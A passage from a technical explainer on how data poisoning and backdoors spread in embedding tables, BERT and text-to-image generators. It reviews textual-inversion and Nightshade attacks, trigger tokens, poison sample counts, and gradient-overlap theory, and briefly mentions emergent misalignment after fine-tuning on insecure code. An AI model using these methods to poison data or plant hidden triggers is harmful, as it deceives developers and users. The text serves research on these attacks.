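Of the six cosines, only the three that involve "dog" change. The vectors for "puppy", "cat" and "teapot" stay where they were, so each has a drift score of exactly 0. Whether the attack has spread to "puppy" depends on the measurement, because the word's drift score is 0 but its cosine with "dog" has fallen from 0.98 to 0.77.

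The attack can also change how a word's neighbours rank. The nearest neighbour of "cat" was "puppy" before the attack and is "dog" after it, although neither "cat" nor "puppy" has moved. A program that looks up the nearest neighbour of "cat" would therefore behave differently.

### Whether the other words really stay put

The toy example assumes that the other rows stay fixed. A real attack on the training text changes them slightly, because each co-occurrence count appears in the rows of both words. Placing "dog" near "whiskers", for example, also adds to the row for "whiskers". The target word's row can gain more. In the résumé attacks, the added text contained up to 13% as many occurrences of the target word as the original text.

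Schuster and colleagues checked how the attack changed word counts, but never compared the retrained vectors of unattacked words with the originals. In one of their benchmark experiments, about 0.3% of the additions to a context word's count were larger than 20, and in 99% of cases the word's total changed by less than 1%. They concluded that the effect on other words' proximities was negligible. In the test with company names, the program's overall F-1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its answers are right, also barely changed. Neither check would show whether the names of a few similar companies, for example, had moved towards place names too.

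This movement is possible because all words in GloVe share the same context vectors. If "dog" starts appearing near "whiskers", training may adjust the context vector of "whiskers" to fit the new count. Training then fits every other word that appears near "whiskers" to the adjusted vector, so "cat" could move even though its counts haven't changed.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out what happens without this route. They wanted to know which newspaper articles give a GloVe table its gender stereotypes, and needed to predict the effect of removing an article without retraining. To make this feasible, they treated the context vectors and the $b$ terms as constants. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each word, and the new word vector is approximately

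$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac1V H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\big]$$

Here $V$ is the number of words, $X_i$ and $\tilde X_i$ are word $i$'s rows of counts before and after the removal, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$, and $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves around $w_i$. If the removal doesn't change the row, the bracket is zero and the word's vector stays the same.

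To test the approximation, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of articles, retrained the tables and measured how strongly they associated science with men and the arts with women. They also measured a second association involving weapons and musical instruments. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with $r^2$ of at least 0.985 in every configuration. This suggests that the shared context vectors matter little for such scores. But each score averages many cosines, mostly between words whose own counts the removal had changed, so an unattacked word could have moved without affecting the score much.

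Testing this directly would require retraining several times both with and without the attack. Brunet and colleagues note that cosines can differ considerably between two embedding tables trained on the same text, because training is random. This variation hides the effect of removing a typical article from that text. The tester would also have to align the tables before comparing individual vectors.

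Brunet and colleagues found that when they removed articles from the training text, rarer words moved more relative to the other test words. A few added sentences can make up a large share of the text in which a rare word appears. Rare words are probably among the 1% of cases in which Schuster and colleagues saw a larger change in a word's total.

Some of the most influential articles that Brunet and colleagues found contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them and some of the words for men or women. Second-order proximity explains their influence. An article that places "her" near a synonym of "astronomy" changes the row for "her", which changes the cosine between "her" and "astronomy" even though the article never mentions "astronomy".

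### Replacing one vector in a finished model

An attacker with access to a finished model can replace one stored vector without altering the training text. Modern text encoders still begin with a lookup table of token vectors, although later layers combine the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence.

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed a single word's vector in BERT, a language model they used to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. They chose a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger and trained only its vector, until almost any text containing the string received the label they wanted. Predictions for texts without the string remained exactly the same, because the vectors and weights used to process those texts had not changed.

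The equivalent for image generators uses textual inversion, a method for teaching a generator a new object from a few pictures. It adds a new entry to the text encoder's table and trains that entry's vector while keeping all the model's weights frozen. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a backdoor by training the new entry on pictures of the wrong object. For example, they made "[V] car" produce a particular backpack. They compared this with a backdoor made with DreamBooth, another method for teaching a generator new objects. DreamBooth adds no entry to the table, and their version of it trains the denoiser.

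Huang and colleagues planted ten backdoors with each method and asked for seven ordinary objects without using the trigger. With textual inversion, a CLIP classifier recognised the right object in at least 99% of the pictures on average, for every object. With DreamBooth, the averages ranged from 6% for fridges to 43% for dogs. They also compared each set of pictures with one from the clean model using FID, where a lower score means the sets are more similar. The models with a textual-inversion backdoor averaged 8.6, and those with a DreamBooth backdoor averaged 74.8. A fresh set of dogs from the clean model scored 8.9 because of random noise alone.

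The DreamBooth result looks more like general damage than spread to related concepts, since results for fridges, bowls and backpacks all got worse and there were no unrelated control prompts. The two methods also differ in their learning rates and number of training steps, so frozen weights may not explain the whole gap.

One test used the phrase "beautiful car" as the trigger for pictures of a dog. Textual inversion turned the whole phrase into one new vocabulary entry, and prompts with only "beautiful" or only "car" still worked normally. DreamBooth kept the phrase's ordinary tokens, and the backdoor affected each word separately.

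Chen and Zhu measured the effect of a textual-inversion backdoor for black-and-white pictures by the change in CLIP score. The changes for prompts about black-and-white pictures largely overlapped with those for the controls, and both clustered around zero. Scores for a few black-and-white prompts fell noticeably more. Chen and Zhu describe the damage as sparse, but they don't explain these outliers or report a significance test for this comparison. In their other experiments, a backdoor made by retraining the encoder clearly lowered the scores of black-and-white prompts.

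The outliers are odd because the CLIP score should not change at all for prompts that don't contain the new entry. If only that entry's vector changed, the clean and backdoored encoders must produce the same embedding for these prompts, and the same denoiser and seed should then produce the same picture. Small differences can arise when a graphics processor performs the same calculation in a different order. Larger ones could mean that the seeds or settings didn't match, or that the attack changed more than one vector. Measuring the drift score on these prompts would help, because a value clearly above 0 would show that the text encoder had changed somewhere else.

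If the new entry's vector was the only difference, the experiment measures the noise in Chen and Zhu's method. The outliers would then be a reason to be cautious about a few bad prompts in their other tests, but not about a shift in the whole distribution.

### What a lookup table can pass on

A changed vector affects every prompt that uses it, including the other words in that prompt. When Huang and colleagues trained the single token "[V]" on pictures of a can, "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) deliberately uses this interaction between words. It trains one new vector to produce its intended object in most prompts, but a different picture when certain other words appear beside it. If the changed vector represents a piece of a word, the change affects every word that contains that piece.

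Programs that search the table can spread the effect to other words. Before the attack on the résumé search engine, the nearest neighbour of "iOS" was "Android". Once the made-up word becomes the nearest neighbour, a search engine that adds only one neighbour per word no longer adds "Android" to a query for "iOS", so an honest applicant who wrote only "Android" may drop out of the results.

A model later trained on the poisoned table can spread the effect further. For example, a name classifier learns from the vectors in the table, so a company name whose vector is in an unexpected place may change what the classifier learns about other names nearby.

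If the rest of the model is frozen, changing one word's vector can affect only the embeddings of prompts that contain that word. Moving the vector for "dog", no matter how far, doesn't change the embedding of "a photo of a puppy". If the attacker trains the encoder's shared weights, that embedding can change too, because the same weights process both words.

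## Why training on one input moves its neighbours

When a training step changes an encoder's shared weights to alter its output for "dog", it can also move the output for "puppy" or any other input. If the step is small, a short derivation shows how far each output will move.

### One small step

Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers that a network with parameters $\theta$ produces for input $x$. A trainer picks an example $x'$ with a desired output and measures the error as a loss $L$. Gradient descent then changes the parameters by

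$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,J(x')^{T}g(x')$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The error signal $g(x')$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each output number for $x'$. $J(x')$ is a table with one row per output number and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. Multiplying $g(x')$ by $J(x')^T$ gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

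The same change in the parameters alters the output for any other input $x$ by about $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$. Substituting the step gives

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\approx-\eta\,K(x,x')\,g(x'),\qquad K(x,x')=J(x)\,J(x')^{T}$$

So the change at $x$ is the learning rate times the overlap $K(x,x')$ times the error signal at $x'$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this overlap its usual name. For a network that outputs a single number, it is

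$$K(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

A parameter adds to the sum only if it affects both outputs. If it pushes them in opposite directions, its contribution is negative.

In a lookup table, "dog" and "puppy" share no parameters, so their overlap is zero. If a trainer freezes an image generator's text encoder and trains only the denoiser, the sum covers only the denoiser's parameters. The overlap between the same two words can therefore differ greatly between attacks on the same generator, depending on which parameters each attack trains.

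Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a version for models that output probabilities:

$$\Delta\log\pi(x)\approx-\eta\,A(x)\,K(x,x')\,\big(\pi(x')-y'\big)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ contains the predicted probabilities of the possible answers, and $y'$ is 1 for the training example's target answer and 0 for the rest. The error signal is the difference between $\pi(x)$ and $y'$. $K$ is the overlap of the raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. The matrix $A(x)=I-\mathbf{1}\pi(x)^T$ accounts for the probabilities having to add up to 1, which means one answer's probability can rise only if others fall.

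Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on a 4 raises the predicted probability of "4" for other 4s, but also for 9s that look similar to the training image. It barely affects predictions for images that look different. After many steps, the network's average predictions mix up 4 with 9 and 5 with 3 more than other pairs.

### Dog, puppy and truck

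The simplest encoder with shared weights is linear: it multiplies its input by a matrix, $f(x)=Wx$. Suppose it receives these vectors, all of length 1:

- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- puppy = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- truck = (0.1, 0, 0.995)

For a linear encoder, the overlap of two inputs is their dot product. A training step on dog changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g\,\text{dog}^T$, which moves any input $x$ by $-\eta\,g\,(\text{dog}\cdot x)$. If the step moves dog by one unit, it moves puppy by 0.8 and truck by 0.1, all in the direction of $-g$. The poisoned data therefore moves puppy most of the way towards the attacker's target for dog, even though it contains no puppy examples.

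Now suppose that puppy has to stay fixed. Only movement along $-g$ matters, so we can do the calculation with a single row of weights. The ordinary step adds (1, 0, 0) to that row. We need a different update $v$ with $v\cdot\text{dog}=1$ and $v\cdot\text{puppy}=0$. The first condition makes the first number 1. The second gives $0.8+0.6\,v_2=0$, so $v_2=-1.33$. The third number can be anything, and setting it to 0 gives the shortest update, (1, −1.33, 0). Its length is 1.67, compared with 1 for the ordinary step.

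The table adds an input along the second axis, which the ordinary step didn't affect, and a "hound" on the opposite side of dog from puppy.

| Input | Vector | Ordinary step | Step that keeps puppy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| truck | (0.1, 0, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| second axis | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.33 |
| hound | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

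Protecting puppy makes movement change more steeply between dog and puppy. The two are 0.63 apart, and the difference between their movements grows from 0.2 to 1. Protecting puppy also shifts damage to other inputs. The input on the second axis, which used to be safe, now moves further than dog does, in the opposite direction, and hound moves twice as far as before.

The closer two inputs are, the larger the update needed to change one without changing the other. If the unit-length embeddings of dog and puppy have cosine similarity $c$, the shortest update that changes the output for dog by 1 and leaves the output for puppy unchanged has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This length is 1.67 when $c$ is 0.8, 3.2 when $c$ is 0.95, and 7.1 when $c$ is 0.99.

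When backdoor training also protects ordinary captions, as in Struppek and colleagues' method, prompts that the protection leaves out may move further than they would have without it. But a real encoder has far more than three directions, so the compensating change may fall where nobody's prompts lie.

A deep network repeats this calculation at every layer. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, that matrix contributes

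$$(h\cdot h')\,(b\cdot b')$$

to the overlap of two examples, where $b$ is the rate at which the network's final output changes with the layer's output. Two inputs overlap at that layer if they arrive there looking alike and the rest of the network also uses the layer's output in a similar way for both.

### How clean examples resist

Models are rarely trained on poisoned examples alone. Suppose a model is trained with a squared-error loss on 900 clean examples of "dog" and 100 poisoned ones, all with the same input. The training steps from the two groups move the output in opposite directions and cancel when it reaches the average of the examples' targets, a tenth of the way from the clean target to the attacker's. This is one reason the ratio of clean to poisoned pictures matters in an image generator.

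Clean examples of "puppy" counteract the poison less directly. They have no effect at first, because the model already gets puppies right and the error signal is zero. They begin to counteract the poison only after it has shifted the model's output for "puppy".

Suppose each step trains the linear encoder on one poisoned dog example and one clean puppy example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and an error signal equal to each example's remaining distance to its target. Puppy drifts for about 140 steps and ends up 0.34 units from its original place, while dog moves 0.58 units. Puppy then moves back, but it doesn't get within 0.05 units of its original place until about step 1,150. The return is slow because the two examples pull nearly the same weights in opposite directions, so most of each step cancels.

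If the clean puppy examples count for a tenth as much, puppy drifts to 0.67 and needs about 8,100 steps to return. Without clean puppy examples, it moves to 0.8 and stays there. The poison therefore moves a region with few clean examples further, and that region may not recover before training stops. The model reaches the steep update from the table only if training continues long enough to fit both the poisoned and the clean examples.

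Some experiments on language models are consistent with this explanation. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), researchers started with question-and-answer data about four types of knowledge, all of which the model already knew, and replaced between 5% and 100% of one type with facts that were new to the model. The damage depended most on whether that type still contained any known facts. A small type with only new facts was more disruptive than one that mixed new and known facts, and some of the damage spread to the other types.

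The effect on neighbours also depends on the size of the error signal. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on a mixture of known and new facts. Its accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. In a repeat run without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. Known facts produce little error, so training on them moves the weights very little.

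Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found that fine-tuning on false facts damaged nearby popular facts more often than nearby rare ones in all four language models they tested. They linked 432,562 facts from Wikipedia into a network, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and treated a fact as popular if many other facts had the same answer. They then fine-tuned the models, which had 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and counted how many answers about other facts changed from right to wrong. Some facts five links away from the replacement were also damaged.

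*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also concludes that facts in a dense region are more vulnerable to edits of nearby facts.

These findings can be consistent with the account, because clean examples can only counteract an update if they are part of the training run. A model may have been trained on thousands of texts about Paris, but those texts don't counteract updates during a short fine-tuning run that leaves them out. A popular answer may also share weights with many more facts, and so overlap more with any given update. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by training the models to keep their original behaviour on a small set of popular facts.

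Another possible explanation is that the rare facts tested may have been unusually well learned. Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that the model had answered correctly at the start, and a model gets fewer rare facts right.

The amount of damage is also a reason for caution. About 35% of the facts flipped among pairs of entities whose names had little in common. Zhang and colleagues checked for general damage with 50 unrelated questions, so few that only a large drop would stand out from chance.

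### Edited facts

Knowledge editing tests the overlap more directly. It changes some of a language model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. If an edit makes the model answer that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the model should also answer that he speaks Arabic, but its answers that don't depend on his citizenship should stay the same. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

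Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured how similar the gradients of two facts are before any edit:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $P(a_x\mid q_x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a_x$ to question $q_x$, and GradSim is the overlap divided by the lengths of the two gradients. Qin and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. They found a correlation of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well related facts changed to match the edits.

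The points in Qin and colleagues' plots form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two separate clusters can produce a high correlation like this one even if GradSim predicts little within each. Qin and colleagues also say that they have shown a correlation but have not shown that it is causal.

The facts that should stay the same are more relevant to poisoning, since nobody wants "puppy" to change when "dog" is poisoned. For these facts, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's log-probability.

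Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) also studied such facts in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, using three models and five editors. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact that the edit didn't target. They measured the size of the change, regardless of whether the right answer gained or lost. Its rank correlation with GradSim ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. The two results are compatible if gradient similarity partly predicts how much an untargeted fact will move but not in which direction.

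Baser and colleagues got better predictions from a simpler quantity, the cosine between the two facts' internal vectors at a single layer. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes under one of the editors, which probably made all the correlations, including GradSim's, higher than they would be for random pairs.

The product $(h\cdot h')(b\cdot b')$ suggests why the simpler measure does better. The editors in this test rewrite weights in a few chosen layers instead of taking ordinary gradient steps through the whole network. If an editor adds a fixed change to one matrix, another fact moves according to how similar its $h$ is to the edited fact's, as in the linear encoder. A gradient over the whole model includes many layers the editor never changes. When an attacker trains all of an encoder's weights, those layers also affect how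 other inputs move, so Baser and colleagues' ranking of the two measures may not hold for poisoning.

### New texts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used ordinary training instead of an editor. They generated 1,320 short texts, each ending with or leading up to one of 12 keywords, and trained a language model on one text at a time. For example, after training on a text that said joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

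Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\text{average over prompts}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}\right]$$

The prompts are the beginnings of other sentences on the same theme as the keyword, such as colours. Priming was much weaker but still present for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries. One would expect this if sentences about colours share more weights with each other than with sentences about jobs, although Sun and colleagues didn't measure the overlap.

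The keyword's probability in its text before training was the best predictor of priming. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 produced priming, while more probable ones produced very little. The relationship held in three model families (PALM-2, Gemma and Llama). It was already visible after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart.

The formula for a single step doesn't explain this threshold, because the keyword's error signal is its probability minus 1, which is almost the same at a probability of 0.001 (−0.999) as at 0.00001 (−0.99999). Over many steps, however, a surprising text keeps producing a large error while the model learns it, whereas an unsurprising text is soon learned and stops producing one. The gradients may also differ, since *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found that unpopular knowledge triggers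 larger ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether memorising a surprising text causes the priming. If it does, memorisation and priming should rise together during training. They rose together over the first five steps in PALM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

In one attempt to reduce priming, they rewrote the texts that caused the most priming so that other words led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PALM-2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts. Since the facts stayed the same, this is better evidence that surprise contributes to spread than a correlation would be.

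In the other, they undid the largest 8% of the parameter changes after training. In PALM-2 this cut priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. Given the formula, it is odd that memorisation survived, because the largest changes should also matter most for the text itself. The model may have learned the text so thoroughly that it could still reproduce it after losing much of the update.

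Ren and Sutherland tested their version of the formula by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various other answers to 500 of those questions. Rephrased versions of the trained answer, which were not in the training data, became slightly more probable at first and less probable later. Random strings of English words became less probable from the beginning.

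Ren and Sutherland explain this as two competing effects. Training on one answer raises the probability of similar answers through the overlap, but it also lowers the probability of all other answers, because probabilities must sum to 1. The increase weakens as the model learns the trained answer and its error signal shrinks. Random words have little overlap with the trained answer, so they never get this increase. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely even as responses to the wrong question, because the model was also training on them directly. This could be one source of false answers after fine-tuning.

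### Overlap without likeness of meaning

Two inputs can have overlapping gradients without having similar meanings, and the reverse also happens. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues found that the original sentence and its negation had very similar gradients. In a bilingual model, the same fact in English and Chinese had a GradSim near zero, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other.

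Editing a fact in a model doesn't reliably update the facts that follow from it. In tests of 100 edits in *SUIT* (2025), models answered only 19% to 26% of the logically implied questions correctly, depending on the editing method. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT answer raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, whatever their subject. The spread of a training update may depend more on shared phrasing than on shared subject matter.

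Training on "dog" is therefore likely to move "puppy" too if the encoder processes the two words in similar ways. A person's judgement that the words are related is only a guide to whether it does. An unrelated prompt that relies on the same weights could move just as much.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate cuts these terms to about a quarter, so the formula works well when the rate is small but may fail when it is large.

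In real networks, the overlap changes during training, although Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in a network of infinite width. Ren and Sutherland calculated it for their digit classifier over 1,000 passes through the data. Its size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most was fairly stable after the early stage. For the language models, this calculation would have taken too much computing power, so they tracked an indirect bound, which was also fairly stable. This supports the prediction that steps on dog will keep affecting puppy more than truck, but not that puppy will keep moving by exactly 0.8.

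The optimiser also matters. Many trainers, including Sun and colleagues, use Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size based on its past gradients. The terms in the sum for $K$ then have different weights, so pairs of inputs with the same unweighted overlap can affect each other by different amounts.

Knowing that two behaviours are linked at the first training step doesn't tell us how to separate them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies language models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code. The link between the narrow examples and the broad misbehaviour was already present in the first gradient step. Removing a set of directions from the model's internal vectors throughout training lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0. Removing the same directions from the weight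 gradient made no difference, which suggests the model could reach the same behaviour through other changes to its weights.

In image generators, the overlap between "dog" and "puppy" varies from step to step because the denoiser's input changes. It may be high at the early steps, when either animal is only a rough outline, and lower at the late ones.

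## Poisoned image generators: damage by distance from the poisoned concept

If shared weights explain the spread, poisoning "dog" should affect "puppy" more than "truck". Shan and colleagues tested something close to this by poisoning a concept in the SDXL generator with Nightshade and recording how often the generator then failed on about 2,000 other concepts at various distances from the poisoned one.

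The researchers attacked four generators. They trained LD-CC, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned images with the poison mixed in. The other three (Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the researchers updated them with the poison and 100,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. The paper's appendix gives the number of LAION images as 50,000.

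The simplest version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats, and it takes 500 to 1,000 such pairs to corrupt a concept. Nightshade instead pairs the captions with photographs of dogs, which look right to a person but have been changed slightly so that the generator's image encoder represents them much like cats. It also needs fewer samples, succeeding 70% to 80% of the time with 50 and more than 84% of the time with 200. In most tests the attacker knew the image encoder of the generator under attack. When the attacker had to prepare the poison with a different generator, 200 samples still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

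These rates come from the CLIP classifier described earlier, which also counts up to 8% of a clean generator's pictures as successes. Adding other words to the prompt made little difference. With 200 poisoned samples in SDXL, the success rate was between 89% and 91% whether the prompt was for a photo of a dog, a blue dog or a dog in the Amazon rainforest.

### Success rate by distance

For the test on neighbours, Shan and colleagues grouped concepts by the L2 distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept.

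| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned samples | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The figures and the main text both show success decreasing as concepts get further from the poisoned concept. The paper's caption for these figures mistakenly describes it as increasing.

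The 1,929 distant concepts serve as a control group. If the attack had made SDXL worse at drawing in general, their rate would have risen too, but it is 5% to 6%, which is normal for a clean generator. A single attack therefore damages concepts near the poisoned one, with no damage to distant concepts that this classifier could detect.

The rates for close concepts are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report a clean error rate for them. The 8% error rate for clean generators comes from 121 test concepts that Shan and colleagues chose to be distinct in meaning. A classifier is more likely to confuse a hound with a dog than a kite with a dog, so the clean rate for close neighbours may be well above 8%. Comparing the columns avoids this problem, because the classifier's usual confusions don't depend on how much poison the generator received. Going from 100 poison samples to 300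 raised the rate by 20 percentage points for concepts up to distance 3, by 19 between 3 and 6, and by 33 between 6 and 9, so at least that much of the damage must come from the poison.

Adding more poison also damages more distant concepts. The closest concepts are nearly all ruined at 200 samples, while those at distances between 6 and 9 keep getting worse as samples are added. This pattern would fit if a picture fails once its concept has moved past some threshold. A neighbour that moves only a third as far as "dog" would then reach the threshold only after "dog" had moved three times that far.

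The outer band also contains many more concepts. After subtracting 5 points for the classifier's errors, 300 samples spoil the equivalent of about 5 concepts up to distance 3, 11 between 3 and 6, and 26 between 6 and 9. So most of the affected concepts are further away than 4.8, the paper's cut-off for related concepts. But the average success rate over all 2,000 concepts would be only about 6% with 100 samples and 8% with 300, so the poisoned generator could be mistaken for a clean one.

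The paper leaves some details of this test open. The classifier it describes has only 121 labels, too few for 2,000 concepts. The paper also doesn't say whether the poisoned captions for "dog" could contain "puppy". Shan and colleagues took the captions from real web images and chose those closest in meaning to the poisoned word. A caption about a dog might well mention her puppies, in which case some of the damage to "puppy" would come from direct training rather than spread from "dog".

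A variant of the attack did not require captions to contain the poisoned word, so some captions named neighbouring concepts. With 100 samples, the success rate rose from 69% to 78% for concepts at distances between 3 and 6, and from 22% to 32% for those between 6 and 9. It stayed at 5% beyond 9. Since naming the neighbours on purpose added only about 10 points, accidental mentions probably explain little of the original effect.

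The success rates also don't measure whether a failed "puppy" image shows a cat or a mangled dog, or whether the attack harms the generator's pictures of cats.

### Artists who share a poisoned style

Poisoning a concept can also damage outputs for prompts that seem far from it. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL, the generator also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan". Whelan is a well-known fantasy artist. A prompt for Van Gogh's style still worked.

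The larger test covered 195 artists, and its prompts named only an artist of the poisoned style. The success rate in SDXL was 77% with 100 samples, 92% with 200 and 99% with 300. In the other three generators, it was 80% or 81% with 100 samples and 96% to 99% with 300.

These rates are about the same as those for concepts up to distance 3. If distance alone determined the damage, "Picasso" would have to be about as close to "cubism" as a synonym is. Shan and colleagues don't report the distances between artists and styles, but if most artists are as far from their styles as "a dragon" is from "fantasy art", text distance predicts this kind of damage poorly.

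One possible explanation is that the generator learned "Picasso" and "cubism" from many of the same pictures. It may then use the same weights to paint flat, angular faces for either prompt, however different the two embeddings are. A simpler explanation is that some poisoned captions for "cubism" contained Picasso's name, since people who write about cubism tend to mention him. In that case, the poisoned data would have directly changed what the generator draws for "Picasso". Testing only artists whose names don't appear in the poisoned captions would help distinguish these explanations.

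The classifier may also make the effect look larger than it is. Picasso painted in several styles, so a clean generator could produce a good Picasso that the classifier doesn't label as cubist. Shan and colleagues don't report the clean generator's rate for artists' names, but such mistakes can't explain the rise from 77% to 99%.

### Damage with a frozen text encoder

Whether the poison changed the embedding of "puppy" depends on whether the text encoder was trainable, which the Nightshade paper doesn't specify. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that the text encoder stays fixed both when training from scratch and when updating a finished model, and cites Nightshade in support. Four of its five authors also worked on Nightshade, so they should know how its models were trained.

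Some evidence suggests that LD-CC's text encoder was not frozen. Shan and colleagues say they followed the exact training configuration of Rombach and colleagues, whose original design trains the text encoder along with the denoiser. However, the distances above come from SDXL, whose encoder was probably frozen.

If the encoder was frozen, all the damage is in the denoiser. The denoiser applies the same cross-attention matrices to every word, so when training on "dog" changes $W_V$, the value vector for "puppy" changes in proportion to the dot product of the two embeddings, as in the linear encoder. Later layers can spread the effect further, because they generate fur and ears for both words.

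Because the encoder is frozen, the attack also can't have altered the distances in the table. Those distances may still be an imperfect measure of what the denoiser receives, since SDXL has two text encoders and Shan and colleagues mention only one in describing how they measured distance.

To look for the change inside the generator, Shan and colleagues plotted cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to a given word. In a clean Stable Diffusion V2, the map for "hat" has the outline of a hat, but after an attack with 200 samples that turned hats into bananas, it has the outline of a banana. This confirms that the generator now connects the word with the wrong object, but it doesn't prove that the cross-attention weights caused the change. The map also depends on the half-finished picture, so if any part of the denoiser starts drawing a banana, the map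 for "hat" may take on its shape.

### How much clean data it takes to resist

Shan and colleagues say Nightshade works because few training images show any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%.

Clean images of neighbouring concepts also help protect a concept. Shan and colleagues compared the success of the simple mislabelling attack with the number of clean training images for 15 objects in LD-CC. Rarer concepts were easier to corrupt, but success correlated only weakly with the number of images of the object alone, and strongly with the combined number for the object and its neighbours. Clean pictures of puppies and huskies therefore seem to help a generator keep drawing dogs correctly, just as poison aimed at "dog" also damages its pictures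 of puppies.

They then added more clean images of related concepts to LD-CC's training data. The amount of poison needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion and averaged 2% of the related clean images.

The 2 per cent figure doesn't apply to models that have already been trained. Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. Two per cent of that is almost 20,000, yet about 100 poisoned samples were enough. The older images probably did little to counter the poison because they weren't part of the update. If related images are as common in an update of 100,000 new images as in a collection of 600 million, the update would include only about 160 of them. The 100 poisoned samples would then make up more than a third of the update's images related to the concept. A larger update, or one that included some of the old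 data, would presumably make the model harder to attack.

The damage also lasted through further training. After Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 samples and then trained it on 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. By the same estimate, only about 330 of those clean images would have shown the concept or one of its neighbours, so the experiment is a weaker test of recovery than the 200,000 figure suggests. It may still be a fair picture of what happens when a company carries on training. Shan and colleagues don't report whether neighbours such as "puppy" recovered sooner than "dog".

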